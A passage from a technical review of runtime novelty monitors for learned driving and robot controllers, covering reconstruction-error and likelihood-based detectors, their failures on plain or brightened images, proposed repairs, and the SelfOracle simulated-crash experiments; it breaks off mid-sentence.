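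In the Berkeley images, a harmless change can add more reconstruction error than an obstacle, as the lamp added more than the child in the earlier example. An image of 64 by 36 pixels has 2,304 pixels. If each pixel has one brightness value from 0 to 1, and a new wall and floor colour leaves every pixel of the reconstruction off by 0.1, the squared errors add up to 2,304 × 0.01 = 23.0. An unfamiliar obstacle that covers 20 pixels, each off by 0.8, adds 20 × 0.64 = 12.8. A threshold of 20 would therefore trigger an alarm for the new colour but not for the obstacle.

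The obstacle would have to cover 36 pixels, a block of six by six, to add as much error as the paint. If it covers 20 pixels at 2 m, it grows to 36 as the car approaches to about 1.5 m, which leaves less room to stop.

An empty frame can score higher than one with the obstacle because the amount the new paint adds varies from frame to frame. In real hallways, the car sees more floor in one place and more wall in another. If the new colour fills only a quarter of the view in the frame with the obstacle, that frame scores 5.8 + 12.8 = 18.6, less than the 23.0 for an empty stretch of hallway where the colour fills the whole view. If the paint added 23.0 to every frame, a frame with the obstacle would still have the highest score, at about 36.

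Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that background pixels also dominate the likelihood in PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. After they trained it on small pictures of clothes, it gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothes, because so much of a digit picture is black background. Across images, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. They then trained a second model on images with randomly altered pixels, so that it learned little except the background, and used the ratio of the two likelihoods as the score. With the original likelihood, the chance that a digit scored as less familiar than a picture of clothes was 0.091, where guessing would give 0.5. The ratio raised this standard measure of detection to 0.996.

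These background effects can make NLL uninformative about obstacles, but the Berkeley score also fell before crashes, probably because a wall fills most of the camera's view just before a car hits it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that generative models give plain images the highest likelihood, even when the training images looked nothing like them. With models trained on small colour photographs, images of a single uniform colour scored as less familiar than real photographs in only 2.4% of comparisons for one type of model and 0.6% for another. When the researchers made images of random noise coarser in steps until each was one flat colour, the likelihood rose at every step.

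Serrà and colleagues used the models PixelCNN++ and Glow rather than VAEs. McAllister and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results from the training building fit it, because a blank wall close to the lens is easy to reconstruct in any building. The VAE had learned every wall in the training building, yet the NLL trigger prevented only 18.3% of crashes there at 50% autonomy and 2.9% at 90%, even fewer than in the new building. The new surroundings therefore cannot be the main reason for the failure.

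Serrà and colleagues corrected for plainness by subtracting the compressed size of the image, in bits per pixel value, from the NLL. A flat grey picture compresses to almost nothing, so its score falls less than a photograph's and its low NLL no longer makes it look familiar. The correction made images of uniform colour perfectly separable from photographs. They tested it on image datasets and not on crashes, so the result does not show that it would help a car.

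### Familiar versions of an unfamiliar scene

McAllister and colleagues kept the VAE but stopped using its error as an alarm. They used it to translate each new image into images that the collision network could handle, in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the camera image into a probability distribution over codes of 32 numbers.
2. The program draws several codes from that distribution.
3. The decoder turns each code into an image. Because it has learned only from familiar images, the result tends to look like the training building.
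4. The collision network predicts the time to collision for each redrawn image and the planned steering commands, using randomly drawn weights or different members of an ensemble.
5. The program calculates the mean μ and the spread σ of all these predictions and applies the rule for calling for help.

In symbols, the method approximates

p(y | x\*, A) = ∭ p(y | x, A, w) · p(w | data) · p(x | z) · p(z | x\*) dw dx dz

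Here x\* is the camera image, z a code, x a redrawn image, A the steering commands, w the network's weights and y the collision. The integral averages over everything the system is unsure of. Computing it exactly is intractable, so the program estimates it from random draws.

A black ceiling produces a high reconstruction error but a low σ. The decoder repaints the ceiling white, so the redrawn image is far from the original. But all the redrawn images show the same open hallway, so the collision predictions agree. The researchers saw this in the texture test, where redrawn images had different colours but led to the same predictions.

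The training images contain no traffic cones. One draw may turn a cone into a familiar object and another may leave the floor nearly clear, so the predictions can disagree and σ can rise. In the cone test, McAllister and colleagues plotted the uncertainty along example routes and found it low in the training environment and high where a cone was in view. Their method also averted more crashes than the collision networks alone, at least when the car drove mostly by itself.

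For the real car, the gains were modest. At 50% autonomy, the redrawn images raised the share of crashes averted by 1.8 percentage points for the bootstrap ensemble and by 6.9 for concrete dropout. At 80%, all four networks gained between 1.3 and 1.9 points. At 90%, the benefit disappeared. The ensemble's share fell from 65.2% to 64.0%, and the others changed by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The 90% level matters most in practice, since a car that needs a person half the time saves little work. All these figures come from one pair of buildings, so gains of a point or two might not recur elsewhere.

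Redrawing can also lose information. In the training building, where the images needed no translation, it lowered the deterministic network's result at 80% autonomy from 96.0% to 91.9%. A code of 32 numbers cannot keep every detail of an image, and some of the lost details may have helped predict crashes.

The method assumes that the training and test buildings share the same underlying factors, such as the position of walls and obstacles, so that one encoder works for both. The researchers found that most new images were assigned codes that were rare in training, but few were assigned codes that never appeared in training, which is why the decoder could still produce sensible images. They acknowledge that the encoder, itself a neural network, may fail on unfamiliar input, and they offer no theoretical guarantee.

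An encoder that confidently turned a cone into clear floor would be especially dangerous. Every redrawn image would show an open path, so the predictions would agree and the car would drive on. Reconstruction error, however, would be high at the cone's pixels. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) similarly describe how safety filters that rely on a learned model of the world can confidently classify risky unfamiliar situations as safe.

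### An unfamiliar place and an unfamiliar frame

A good case can be made for the MIT car despite these results. The second Berkeley building was unfamiliar throughout, and the researchers adjusted the NLL threshold until the car called for help on a chosen share of the recordings. Their table therefore measures how well NLL picks out the dangerous frames within an unfamiliar building. Richter and Roy wanted the alarm to recognise novel environments, and Richter writes of the types of environment familiar to the car, so both judge familiarity by place.

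If that system had worked as intended, it would have driven cautiously through the whole second building without needing to rank one frame above another. On the Berkeley scale, this counts as no autonomy. For the MIT car, it meant only a slower trip, because its fallback was to drive carefully rather than call for help.

The Berkeley data also suggest that some caution was justified in the new building because it was unfamiliar, even though the unfamiliarity of individual frames there was not a reasonable warning about the network. At 90% autonomy, the deterministic network missed 11.3% of crashes in the training building and 49.3% in the new one. Part of this increase may have other causes, because the network had trained on the recordings from the first building and crashes may have been more common in the second. But a collision network that misses about half of the crashes is a poor basis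 for driving fast.

The reply depends on the detector recognising the new building, but when McAllister and colleagues plotted the NLLs of images from both buildings, the two sets overlapped considerably. If familiar scores followed a bell curve, and scores in the new building had the same spread but averaged one standard deviation higher, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the familiar scores would catch only about 9% of the new frames. A car that checked each frame separately would then drive fast through most of the new building.

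Averaging over 25 independent frames would let the same one-in-a-hundred threshold catch the new building more than 99% of the time, because random differences between frames largely cancel out. But consecutive frames look alike, so the car would need views from many parts of the building and would have to drive slowly until it had them. Averaging also hides brief hazards. If the obstacle in the earlier calculation appears in one frame out of 25, it raises the average by only 0.5.

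*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a compromise in which the monitor combines novelty scores over a sliding window of recent observations. The monitor measures novelty in the features that the robot's controller extracts from the images, so details the controller discards should affect the score less.

Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, judge whole environments by how well the robot performs in them rather than by comparing images. They train a controller with a mathematical guarantee on its average performance in environments like those used for training. If it performs worse than the guarantee allows in new environments, that is evidence that the new environments are of a different kind. A black ceiling would cause an alarm only if it made the robot drive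 worse. The disadvantage is that the robot has to perform poorly before there is evidence for an alarm, which for a car could mean the crashes that the alarm was supposed to prevent.

A car that treated the whole second building as unfamiliar would also have lost the benefit of the collision networks' predictions. The networks had not been trained on that building, yet at 50% autonomy they averted between 82% and 90% of the crashes without the VAE. The car would have been just as cautious in the texture test, where only the walls and floors looked different. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid such false alarms by limiting the comparison to the parts of an image that affect steering.

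## The Yale driving tests and images that are reconstructed too well

Chen and colleagues at Yale wanted a novelty trigger that would ignore clouds, shop signs and other details that don't affect steering. In their 2019 and 2020 experiments, some unfamiliar images had a lower reconstruction error than the autoencoder's training images, so the trigger did not fire.

### Reconstructing only what the steering network uses

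The controller in these tests was a network that turned one image from a front-facing camera into a steering angle. In 2019, the researchers used a method called VisualBackProp to compute a saliency map for each image, a greyscale picture that is brightest where the pixels contributed most to the steering angle. The network's deep layers respond to the features most relevant to the output but locate them only coarsely, while its shallow layers keep fine detail. VisualBackProp averages the responses in each layer, then enlarges the deep averages and combines them with the shallower ones until the map is as large as the image.

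The autoencoder trained on these maps instead of the photographs. It compressed the 9,600 pixels of each map to 16 numbers. In an unfamiliar scene, the steering network should fail to find the features it had learned, so the map would be garbled and the autoencoder would reconstruct it badly.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patches of 11 by 11 pixels:

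SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

For a patch with an average brightness of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives a mean squared error of 0.01 and an SSIM of 0.98. Random noise with a variance of 0.01 gives the same squared error but an SSIM of 0.67. The researchers counted this difference as an advantage of SSIM, because earlier work had found image networks more robust to changes in brightness than to noise.

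The Yale researchers trained on the Udacity dataset, more than 45,000 images from real driving in Mountain View, California. They tested 500 held-out Udacity images and 500 from a model car on an indoor road. The reconstructions had an average SSIM of about 0.7 for the Udacity images and almost 0 for the indoor ones, and the detector flagged every indoor image. With squared error, saliency maps separated the two sets better than photographs did, and SSIM separated them further. The gap between clean and noisy Udacity images was smaller, because the lane markings were still visible in the noisy images' saliency maps. Squared error could not separate the noisy images from the clean ones at all.

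None of these tests measured false alarms from harmless changes such as a new wall colour. Measuring them would require images of a familiar road with altered surroundings and confirmation that the steering was still adequate. The researchers said their detector did not check whether the steering angle was correct.

### Indoor images that passed as familiar roads

A year later, *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Chen, Yoon and Shao, added a third dataset, from Comma.ai, also collected on real roads. They trained on each dataset in turn and tested on the other two, which gave six pairs. For each pair they compared five detectors: an autoencoder and a VAE, each tested with photographs and with saliency maps, and a new detector that predicts steering error. The autoencoders used squared error, so the comparison left out the combination of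 saliency maps and SSIM that had worked best in 2019.

The detectors almost always flagged either all of the unfamiliar images or none of them. Across the 30 combinations of detector and dataset pair, they flagged every unfamiliar image in 21, none in seven, and 39% and 5% in the other two.

In one of the failures, the plain autoencoder was trained on Udacity photographs of Mountain View streets and tested on the indoor road. The indoor scenes were much simpler than the streets, and the autoencoder reconstructed them with less error than its training images. Lowering the threshold would not have solved this, because the trigger would have fired on ordinary streets before it caught most of the indoor images.

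The plain autoencoder trained on Comma.ai photographs flagged all of the same indoor images. Whether an image is simple enough to pass therefore also depends on the training set, so an engineer cannot tell from the image alone.

The 5% result came from the VAE with saliency maps, also trained on Comma.ai and tested indoors. With photographs, the VAE flagged every image. Chen and colleagues note that the two datasets have similar lane markings, so removing the surroundings may have removed most of the difference between them. But the ordinary autoencoder with saliency maps flagged every image for this pair of datasets, so similar markings cannot fully explain the result.

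It is also unclear whether the 5% result was a failure. If the Comma.ai network could follow the indoor lane markings, not triggering the fallback was correct. The comparison counts every image from another dataset as one the detector should flag, whether or not the steering network could handle it.

### A brighter road

The brightness test did compare the monitors with steering error. Chen and colleagues brightened Udacity images in steps, up to 1.5 times the original brightness, to imitate a scene washed out by strong sun. Steering error grew with brightness, while the reconstruction losses of the autoencoders and VAEs barely changed. A person could clearly see the difference at 1.3 times the original brightness.

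This result undermines the earlier reason for preferring SSIM. A score that changes only slightly with brightness is a poor choice for a steering network that is sensitive to brightness. However, the researchers plotted normalised curves, so the test shows that the steering got worse, but not by how many degrees or whether a car would have left its lane.

They suggest that squared error is not very sensitive to brightness. This can only be part of the explanation, because brightening an image does increase its squared difference from the original. The monitor compares the bright image with its reconstruction, not with the original, and an autoencoder trained on roads in sun and shade can probably reconstruct a road at many brightness levels. The reconstruction then gets brighter along with the input, so the difference stays small, as it did for the bright image in the two-pixel example.

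Reconstruction error also failed to detect small perturbations designed to mislead the steering network. In one example, a change invisible to the eye moved the predicted steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees. The errors of perturbed images overlapped heavily with those of training images. Using saliency maps reduced the overlap, but much of it remained. The reconstruction error of a photograph doesn't depend on the steering network, so a tiny change in the pixels changes the error only slightly, even when it changes the angle a lot.

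### Training a second network to predict steering error

The new detector in the 2020 paper does not reconstruct anything. It estimates how wrong the steering angle is:

n(x) ≈ |y − p(x)|

Here p(x) is the steering network's predicted angle and y is the correct angle, which is available only during training. The detector receives the saliency map and the ten numbers in the steering network's last hidden layer. It learns which combinations of these inputs go with an accurate angle and which go with a large error.

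Both networks train together. After each update of the steering network, the program computes the saliency maps and trains the detector on the current steering errors. It then perturbs the same images to make the steering worse and trains the detector again on the results. Without this second pass, the detector would train on few large errors. Training the detector does not alter the steering network, so the steering is as accurate as it would be without the detector.

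The predicted error rose with the actual steering error, both when images were deliberately perturbed and when their brightness changed. The brightness result is the stronger evidence, because the detector had trained on the kind of perturbations used in the other test. Chen and colleagues removed the saliency maps, the perturbed images and the joint training one at a time, and each removal made perturbed images harder to separate from training images. On images from other datasets, most of these reduced versions did as well as the full detector, which did about as well as the autoencoders.

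Unlike an autoencoder, the detector needs a correct steering angle for every training image, so it lacks one of the autoencoder's main advantages. Like the controller, it is a network trained on a limited set of images. In a scene unlike any of them, the controller may return a wrong angle and the detector may still predict a small error. The researchers do not guarantee that the detector works on every kind of unfamiliar input, and no car drove with it switched on.

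### Why plain images have a low error

An autoencoder's short code cannot store every leaf and brick in an image of a street, and the lost detail adds to the reconstruction error. An image of a bare floor has little fine detail to lose. Suppose the autoencoder blurs a familiar street and is off by 0.1 at a typical pixel, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.01. If it gets the shade of an unfamiliar floor wrong by 0.05, the error is 0.0025, a quarter of the street's.

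Low contrast reduces reconstruction error, and in a linear autoencoder the effect can be calculated exactly. Halving an image's deviation from the average training image halves the difference between the image and its reconstruction at every pixel, so the squared error falls to a quarter. Fading an unfamiliar image far enough towards the average would therefore bring its error below any threshold above zero.

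*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a similar effect in autoencoders that reconstruct a classifier's internal features instead of pixels. Classifiers tend to respond weakly to unfamiliar images, and weak responses have small reconstruction errors. The paper proposes dividing the error by the size of the original response. In the linear example, the halved deviation would then score the same as the full one.

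Deeper autoencoders behave similarly in experiments. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one. The AUC was 1.0 for random noise, 0.175 for photographs of house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images, which means that a grey image almost always counted as more familiar than a photograph of the kind the network had trained on.

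Blur can have the same effect. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE on sharp images and then gave it strongly blurred ones. Reconstruction quality rose from 27.59 to 37.01 decibels, so the squared error was almost nine times smaller. A robot's camera images blur when the robot shakes or turns quickly, so a monitor with this fault could rate images as most familiar just when they give the controller the least detail.

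### Foreign images that a model rates as more likely

Researchers had already found this problem in models that assign a likelihood to each image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. The result was 3.464 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs, 2.389 for house numbers and 0.589 for images of a single colour. VAEs and PixelCNN also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

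Their explanation starts from two sets of images with the same average but different spreads. Near that average, the difference in mean log-likelihood is approximately

E_foreign[log p] − E_training[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_foreign − Σ_training)}

H describes how sharply log p curves at the shared average, and each Σ describes how widely a set of images spreads around that average. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. If log p has a peak at the average, H is negative, so a foreign set of images with a smaller spread gets a higher average likelihood.

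Suppose a model fits its training images perfectly by describing each pixel value with a bell curve that has a variance of 0.04. Foreign images with the same average but a variance of 0.01 then have a higher log-likelihood than the training images, by an average of (0.04 − 0.01)/(2 × 0.04) = 0.375 per pixel value. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so the total difference is 1,152.

In the real datasets, the house numbers had variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the house numbers as lying within the photographs' distribution. As they predicted, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets.

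The derivation assumes that the averages are close, and it keeps only the first terms of an expansion, which the researchers call a crude approximation. They applied it to a restricted version of Glow that stretches or shrinks the space of images by the same factor everywhere. For that version, the result holds for any network weights, as long as the log-density of the model's reference distribution never curves upwards. The derivation does not cover VAEs, so for a VAE monitor on a robot, the evidence comes from experiments. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

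### Low errors far from the training data and between groups

Images that aren't plain can also get a low error. Bouman and Heskes' proof about distant points covers only fully trained linear autoencoders, but they suggest that something similar happens in networks with ReLU units, which also behave linearly far enough from the data. In their two-dimensional examples, the region of low error extended well past the training points, although the encoder and decoder did not always match well enough for it to continue indefinitely.

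Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided this problem, but when the training points formed two separate groups, the error could be low in the empty space between them. Bouman and Heskes found the same weakness in an image autoencoder with mostly ReLU units and a sigmoid output, trained on the digits 0 and 1. One blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 1.61. A robot that trains in both corridors and car parks also has two groups of training images, and a scene with features of both might pass as familiar even if the controller has never steered through one.

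These images came from a deliberate search, but in the Yale brightness test a change well within the range of ordinary daylight was enough. Some generalisation is also desirable, since one low-error region in the digit experiment contained an unusually slanted 1, which a monitor should accept.

Bouman and Heskes constructed their anomaly in an experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7. Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured detection on ordinary handwritten digits, where the original design had an AUC of 0.866. A detector can therefore rank most real test images correctly and still give a very low error to an image that someone found by searching for low error.

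### Repairs

Yoon and colleagues changed the training so that a low error on foreign images has a cost. They turned the reconstruction error r(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−r(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω makes the total probability equal to one. If the network reconstructs grey images well, it therefore gives them probability that could have gone to the training images. During training, the program starts from the decoder's outputs and searches for images with a low reconstruction error. It then raises the error on those images and lowers it on the training images. These adjustments cancel out once the images it finds look like the training images.

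This normalized autoencoder raised the AUC on grey images from 0.006 to 0.963. The search adds computation to training, but a robot would compute the error exactly as before. The researchers worked with images of 32 by 32 pixels and chose the settings using a separate set of unfamiliar images, which a robot's designer may not have. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) also aims for an error that rises wherever training data are rare.

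Two other methods correct the likelihood after training. Serrà and colleagues subtract an image's compressed size, and *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) uses a ratio of two likelihoods from a VAE with several layers of codes. The table shows the AUC for detecting house numbers when CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset.

| Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized autoencoder (Yoon and colleagues) | 0.175 | 0.920 |
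| Compressed size, with Glow (Serrà and colleagues) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Likelihood ratio (*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*) | 0.083 | 0.811 |

The gains shrink when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the compression correction raised Glow's AUC only from 0.582 to 0.736 and PixelCNN++'s only from 0.526 to 0.535. A new street is probably closer to this case than to the house numbers.

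A less demanding remedy is to treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious too. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out that the most likely image need not look like a typical one. If every pixel varies independently around mid-grey, the all-grey image has the highest density, but the model will practically never generate it. Their test flags a group of images when its average negative log-likelihood is too far from the training average in either direction. It detected several of the foreign datasets that a check for low likelihood had missed, though its success on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between models.

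A robot could apply the same idea to reconstruction error by triggering the fallback below the 0.5th percentile as well as above the 99.5th, which would keep false alarms on familiar frames at about 1%. This might have caught some of the indoor images at Yale, but it would not have caught the brightened images, whose errors stayed in the normal range. It could also miss a strange object in a plain scene if the background's low error offset the object's high error.

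Yamaç and colleagues train the autoencoder on altered copies of familiar images. For a familiar image s and an altered copy s̃, with reconstruction ŝ, they add the loss

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d is a distance between images and α sets a margin. The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean original. The second penalises a reconstruction that stays too close to the altered copy, so that altered images end up with a high error. They also train a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, to catch anomalies that the first one reconstructs well.

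On the digits 4, 5 and 7, these changes and a longer code raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.929. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine accounted for a little under half of the gain. On blurred photographs, the average AUC was 0.903, compared with 0.133 for the VAE. The method also reached 0.958 on rain, although the alterations used in training included artificial blur but no rain. Its guarantee covers only those alterations, and the researchers did not test it on driving or any other control task.

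Engineers can also look for the fault before deploying a monitor. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the codes for images that the autoencoder reconstructs well but that look nothing like the training data. With two-number codes, they could check a grid of points. For longer codes, they suggest an optimisation that adjusts the code step by step to reduce the error. The search can reveal a faulty monitor, but failing to find such images doesn't prove that a monitor is reliable. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, also warns against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

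## SelfOracle and the prediction of simulated crashes

The Yale researchers measured steering errors on recorded images, where a wrong angle could not cause a crash. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) had neural networks drive simulated cars in bad weather and checked whether reconstruction error rose before the cars crashed or left the road. Their monitor, SelfOracle, raised an alarm before 77% of these failures. This is the strongest evidence that reconstruction error can rise before a controller fails, but it is hard to interpret because bad weather both changes the images and makes driving harder.

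### Setting a threshold from normal driving

SelfOracle uses a reconstructor, a network trained only on images from normal driving. The researchers tried five. Four were autoencoders that rebuild one image at a time: one with a single hidden layer, one with five layers, a convolutional one and a VAE. The fifth was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which predicts the current frame from the preceding ones. Its error is the difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

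The program calculates the mean squared error over pixels for every training image, then fits a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, with the density

f(e) = βᵅ eᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here e is the reconstruction error, α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ(α) makes the total probability equal to one. The program uses the α and β that make the observed errors most probable. An engineer then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the value that errors drawn from the fitted distribution exceed with probability ε.

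A fitted curve is useful when ε is very small. The researchers had 32,243 training images from one of their tracks. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, only about three of those images would lie above the threshold, so a percentile taken directly from the data would depend on very few images. The curve uses all the errors, but its estimate relies on the assumption that rare errors follow the same curve as common ones. Other monitors avoid this assumption by ranking new scores against a calibration set.

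For a VAE and the controller DAVE-2, Stocco and colleagues obtained α = 15 and β = 392. The average error is then 15/392 = 0.038. To find the threshold for ε = 1%, multiply the error by 2β, which turns the Gamma distribution into a standard chi-squared distribution with 2α = 30 degrees of freedom. The 99th percentile of that distribution is 50.89, so

θ = 50.89 / (2 × 392) = 0.065

The same calculation gives thresholds of 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 0.076 for 1 in 1,000, and 0.086, more than twice the average error, for 1 in 10,000. Stocco and colleagues mention the two lower rates as examples of acceptable ones, but in their experiment the monitor missed nearly all the failures at any false-alarm rate below 1%.

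"Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems" justifies the Gamma curve by assuming that the error at each pixel is normally distributed around zero, so that the sum of the squared errors approximately follows a Gamma distribution. If 10,000 pixels had independent errors of equal size, however, the shape parameter α would be 5,000 and the total would hardly vary from frame to frame. An α of 15 corresponds to only 30 independent errors. Whole regions of the image must therefore be easy or hard to reconstruct together, and the Gamma curve is better seen as a convenient fit than as a consequence of the errors at individual pixels.

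While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k frames and compares the average with θ, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm. Varying k between 4 and 15 frames made little difference. This smoothing may be why the VAE raised false alarms in only 0.2% of sunny driving at the 1% setting.

### Seventy-two simulated drives

The researchers ran the experiment in the Udacity simulator, a driving program built on a game engine, on three circuits: Lake, Jungle and Mountain. They drove ten laps of each in sunshine and collected 124,638 images. They used these images to train the reconstructors and three controllers that imitate a human driver's steering, Epoch, Chauffeur and Nvidia's DAVE-2. They trained the controllers until all three could drive several sunny laps without a failure.

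Each controller then drove two laps of each circuit in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations: sunshine, a cycle of day and night, rain, fog, snow, and the day–night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The intensity of the weather rose and fell in a 60-second loop, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 drops per second. The car had a top speed of 30 mph. After a failure, the simulator put it back on the road.

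The researchers ran SelfOracle on the recordings, so no car braked in response to an alarm. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct if it fell in the window that ended 50 frames, a little over four seconds, before a failure. The gap represents the time available for a driver or an automatic system to react. An alarm in any window of safe driving counted as false.

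The table shows the results for a threshold set at a 5% false-alarm rate. "Changed conditions" means any conditions other than steady sunshine. The AUC is the chance that a window before a failure scores higher than a safe window.

| Detector | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, sunshine | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.924 |
| Simple autoencoder | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 0.907 |
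| Deep autoencoder | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.911 |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.915 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.864 |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.799 |

At the 1% setting, the VAE predicted 55.9% of failures and the simple autoencoder 59.7%, each with false alarms in about 5% of safe windows in changed conditions. The simple autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer, therefore did about as well as the more elaborate VAE. The LSTM ranked windows almost as well as the VAE but predicted few failures, so its threshold, set from normal driving alone, was too high.

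DeepRoad, the competing method, also checks for unfamiliar images but doesn't reconstruct them. It passes each image through a network trained to classify photographs, reduces the network's responses to three numbers and measures how far these are from those of the training images. It predicted fewer than half as many failures as the VAE at a similar false-alarm rate, and took 45 milliseconds per prediction, compared with three for the autoencoders. Stocco and colleagues had to write their own version of DeepRoad because the original code was unavailable, and they gave it 3,000 training images, five times as many as its inventors had used.

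### Rain alters the image and the driving together

Heavy rain streaks the image, which raises the reconstruction error, and it also hides the road from the controller. The error could therefore predict crashes just because it rises with rain. Testing whether the error does more than detect rain requires looking at the changed conditions that the cars handled safely.

Stocco and colleagues counted an alarm as false if the car drove through changed conditions, such as light fog, without a failure. With the 5% threshold, the VAE raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones in changed conditions, so only 28% of its alarms preceded a failure. The false-alarm rate was more than twice as high as in sunshine. The researchers expected this, because the weakest weather effects often change the image without causing a failure.

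*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, includes an illustration with a threshold of 0.025. The reconstruction error was 0.0137 in sunshine, 0.0267 in light rain and 0.0588 in heavy rain at night. The car left the road in heavy rain. In light rain it drifted from the centre but stayed on the road, although the error was slightly above the threshold.

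The false-alarm rate also depends on how the researchers counted long alarms. They assumed that the first alarm would start the fallback, so they left out further false alarms that followed without a break. In changed conditions, the convolutional autoencoder had 16,242 safe windows at the 1% setting, where it raised no alarms, while the VAE had only 8,649 at the 5% setting. If all the missing windows were repeated alarms, the VAE's error was above the threshold in about 53% of the safe windows. A car that slows down until the error falls again, like the one at MIT, would then spend about half of its safe driving in these conditions at reduced speed, although the repeated alarms would matter little to a car that pulls over at the first one.

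The three controllers drove the same circuits in the same weather, but Chauffeur had 121 scored failures, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. The VAE predicted a similar share of each controller's failures, but only 20% of its alarms for Chauffeur preceded a failure, compared with 32–33% for the others. Its score depends only on the image, so the monitor could not adjust for a better controller.

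Changes in the weather also make the high AUC harder to interpret. Rain, fog and snow grew heavier and lighter during each run, so a monitor could rank dangerous windows above safe ones by recognising heavy weather. A rain gauge and a light meter might have predicted many of the same crashes. Unlike the new wall textures in the Berkeley test, none of the eight conditions changed the scenery without affecting driving. The experiment therefore supports using reconstruction error to detect weather too severe for the controller, but gives no reason to expect fewer false alarms from harmless visual changes, such as a repainted barrier.

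A more demanding test would hold the weather constant. If a car passes the same bend twice in equally heavy rain and crashes only once, a score that usefully predicts failure should be higher before the crash than on the safe pass, while a score that only measures rain would be the same both times.

The timing of the alarms also suggests that SelfOracle detected the weather more than the approaching crash. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers required earlier alarms, even 60 frames, or about six seconds, before the failure. At 30 mph a car covers about 80 metres in that time, so it may not yet have reached the bend where it would leave the road. Stocco and colleagues found the result surprising and advised caution, because they had designed the weather to build up smoothly and the images were already abnormal long before a failure. Six seconds' notice is still useful for a robot, but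 the alarm may stay on throughout a long rainstorm.

### False alarms on sunny laps

In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Stocco and Tonella tried to reduce SelfOracle's false alarms. They compared each alarm with how well the car was driving at that moment, measured by its distance from the centre of the road and by the controller's uncertainty. The distance limit was 0.5 metres on the narrow Jungle circuit and 1.5 metres on the others. They estimated uncertainty from the spread of 128 steering predictions made with dropout.

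On sunny laps of the three circuits, where the original VAE and the controller had both trained, the VAE's error exceeded its threshold on 469 frames. The car was driving well, close to the centre of the road, on 415 of these frames (88%), and the controller's uncertainty was low on 411.

The cause was an imbalance in the training images. Some parts of a circuit appear in few images, so the VAE learns to reconstruct them less well. DAVE-2 was trained on the same circuits but handled the rare views better.

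In weighted retraining, the program retrains the autoencoder and gives each image a weight based on its reconstruction error:

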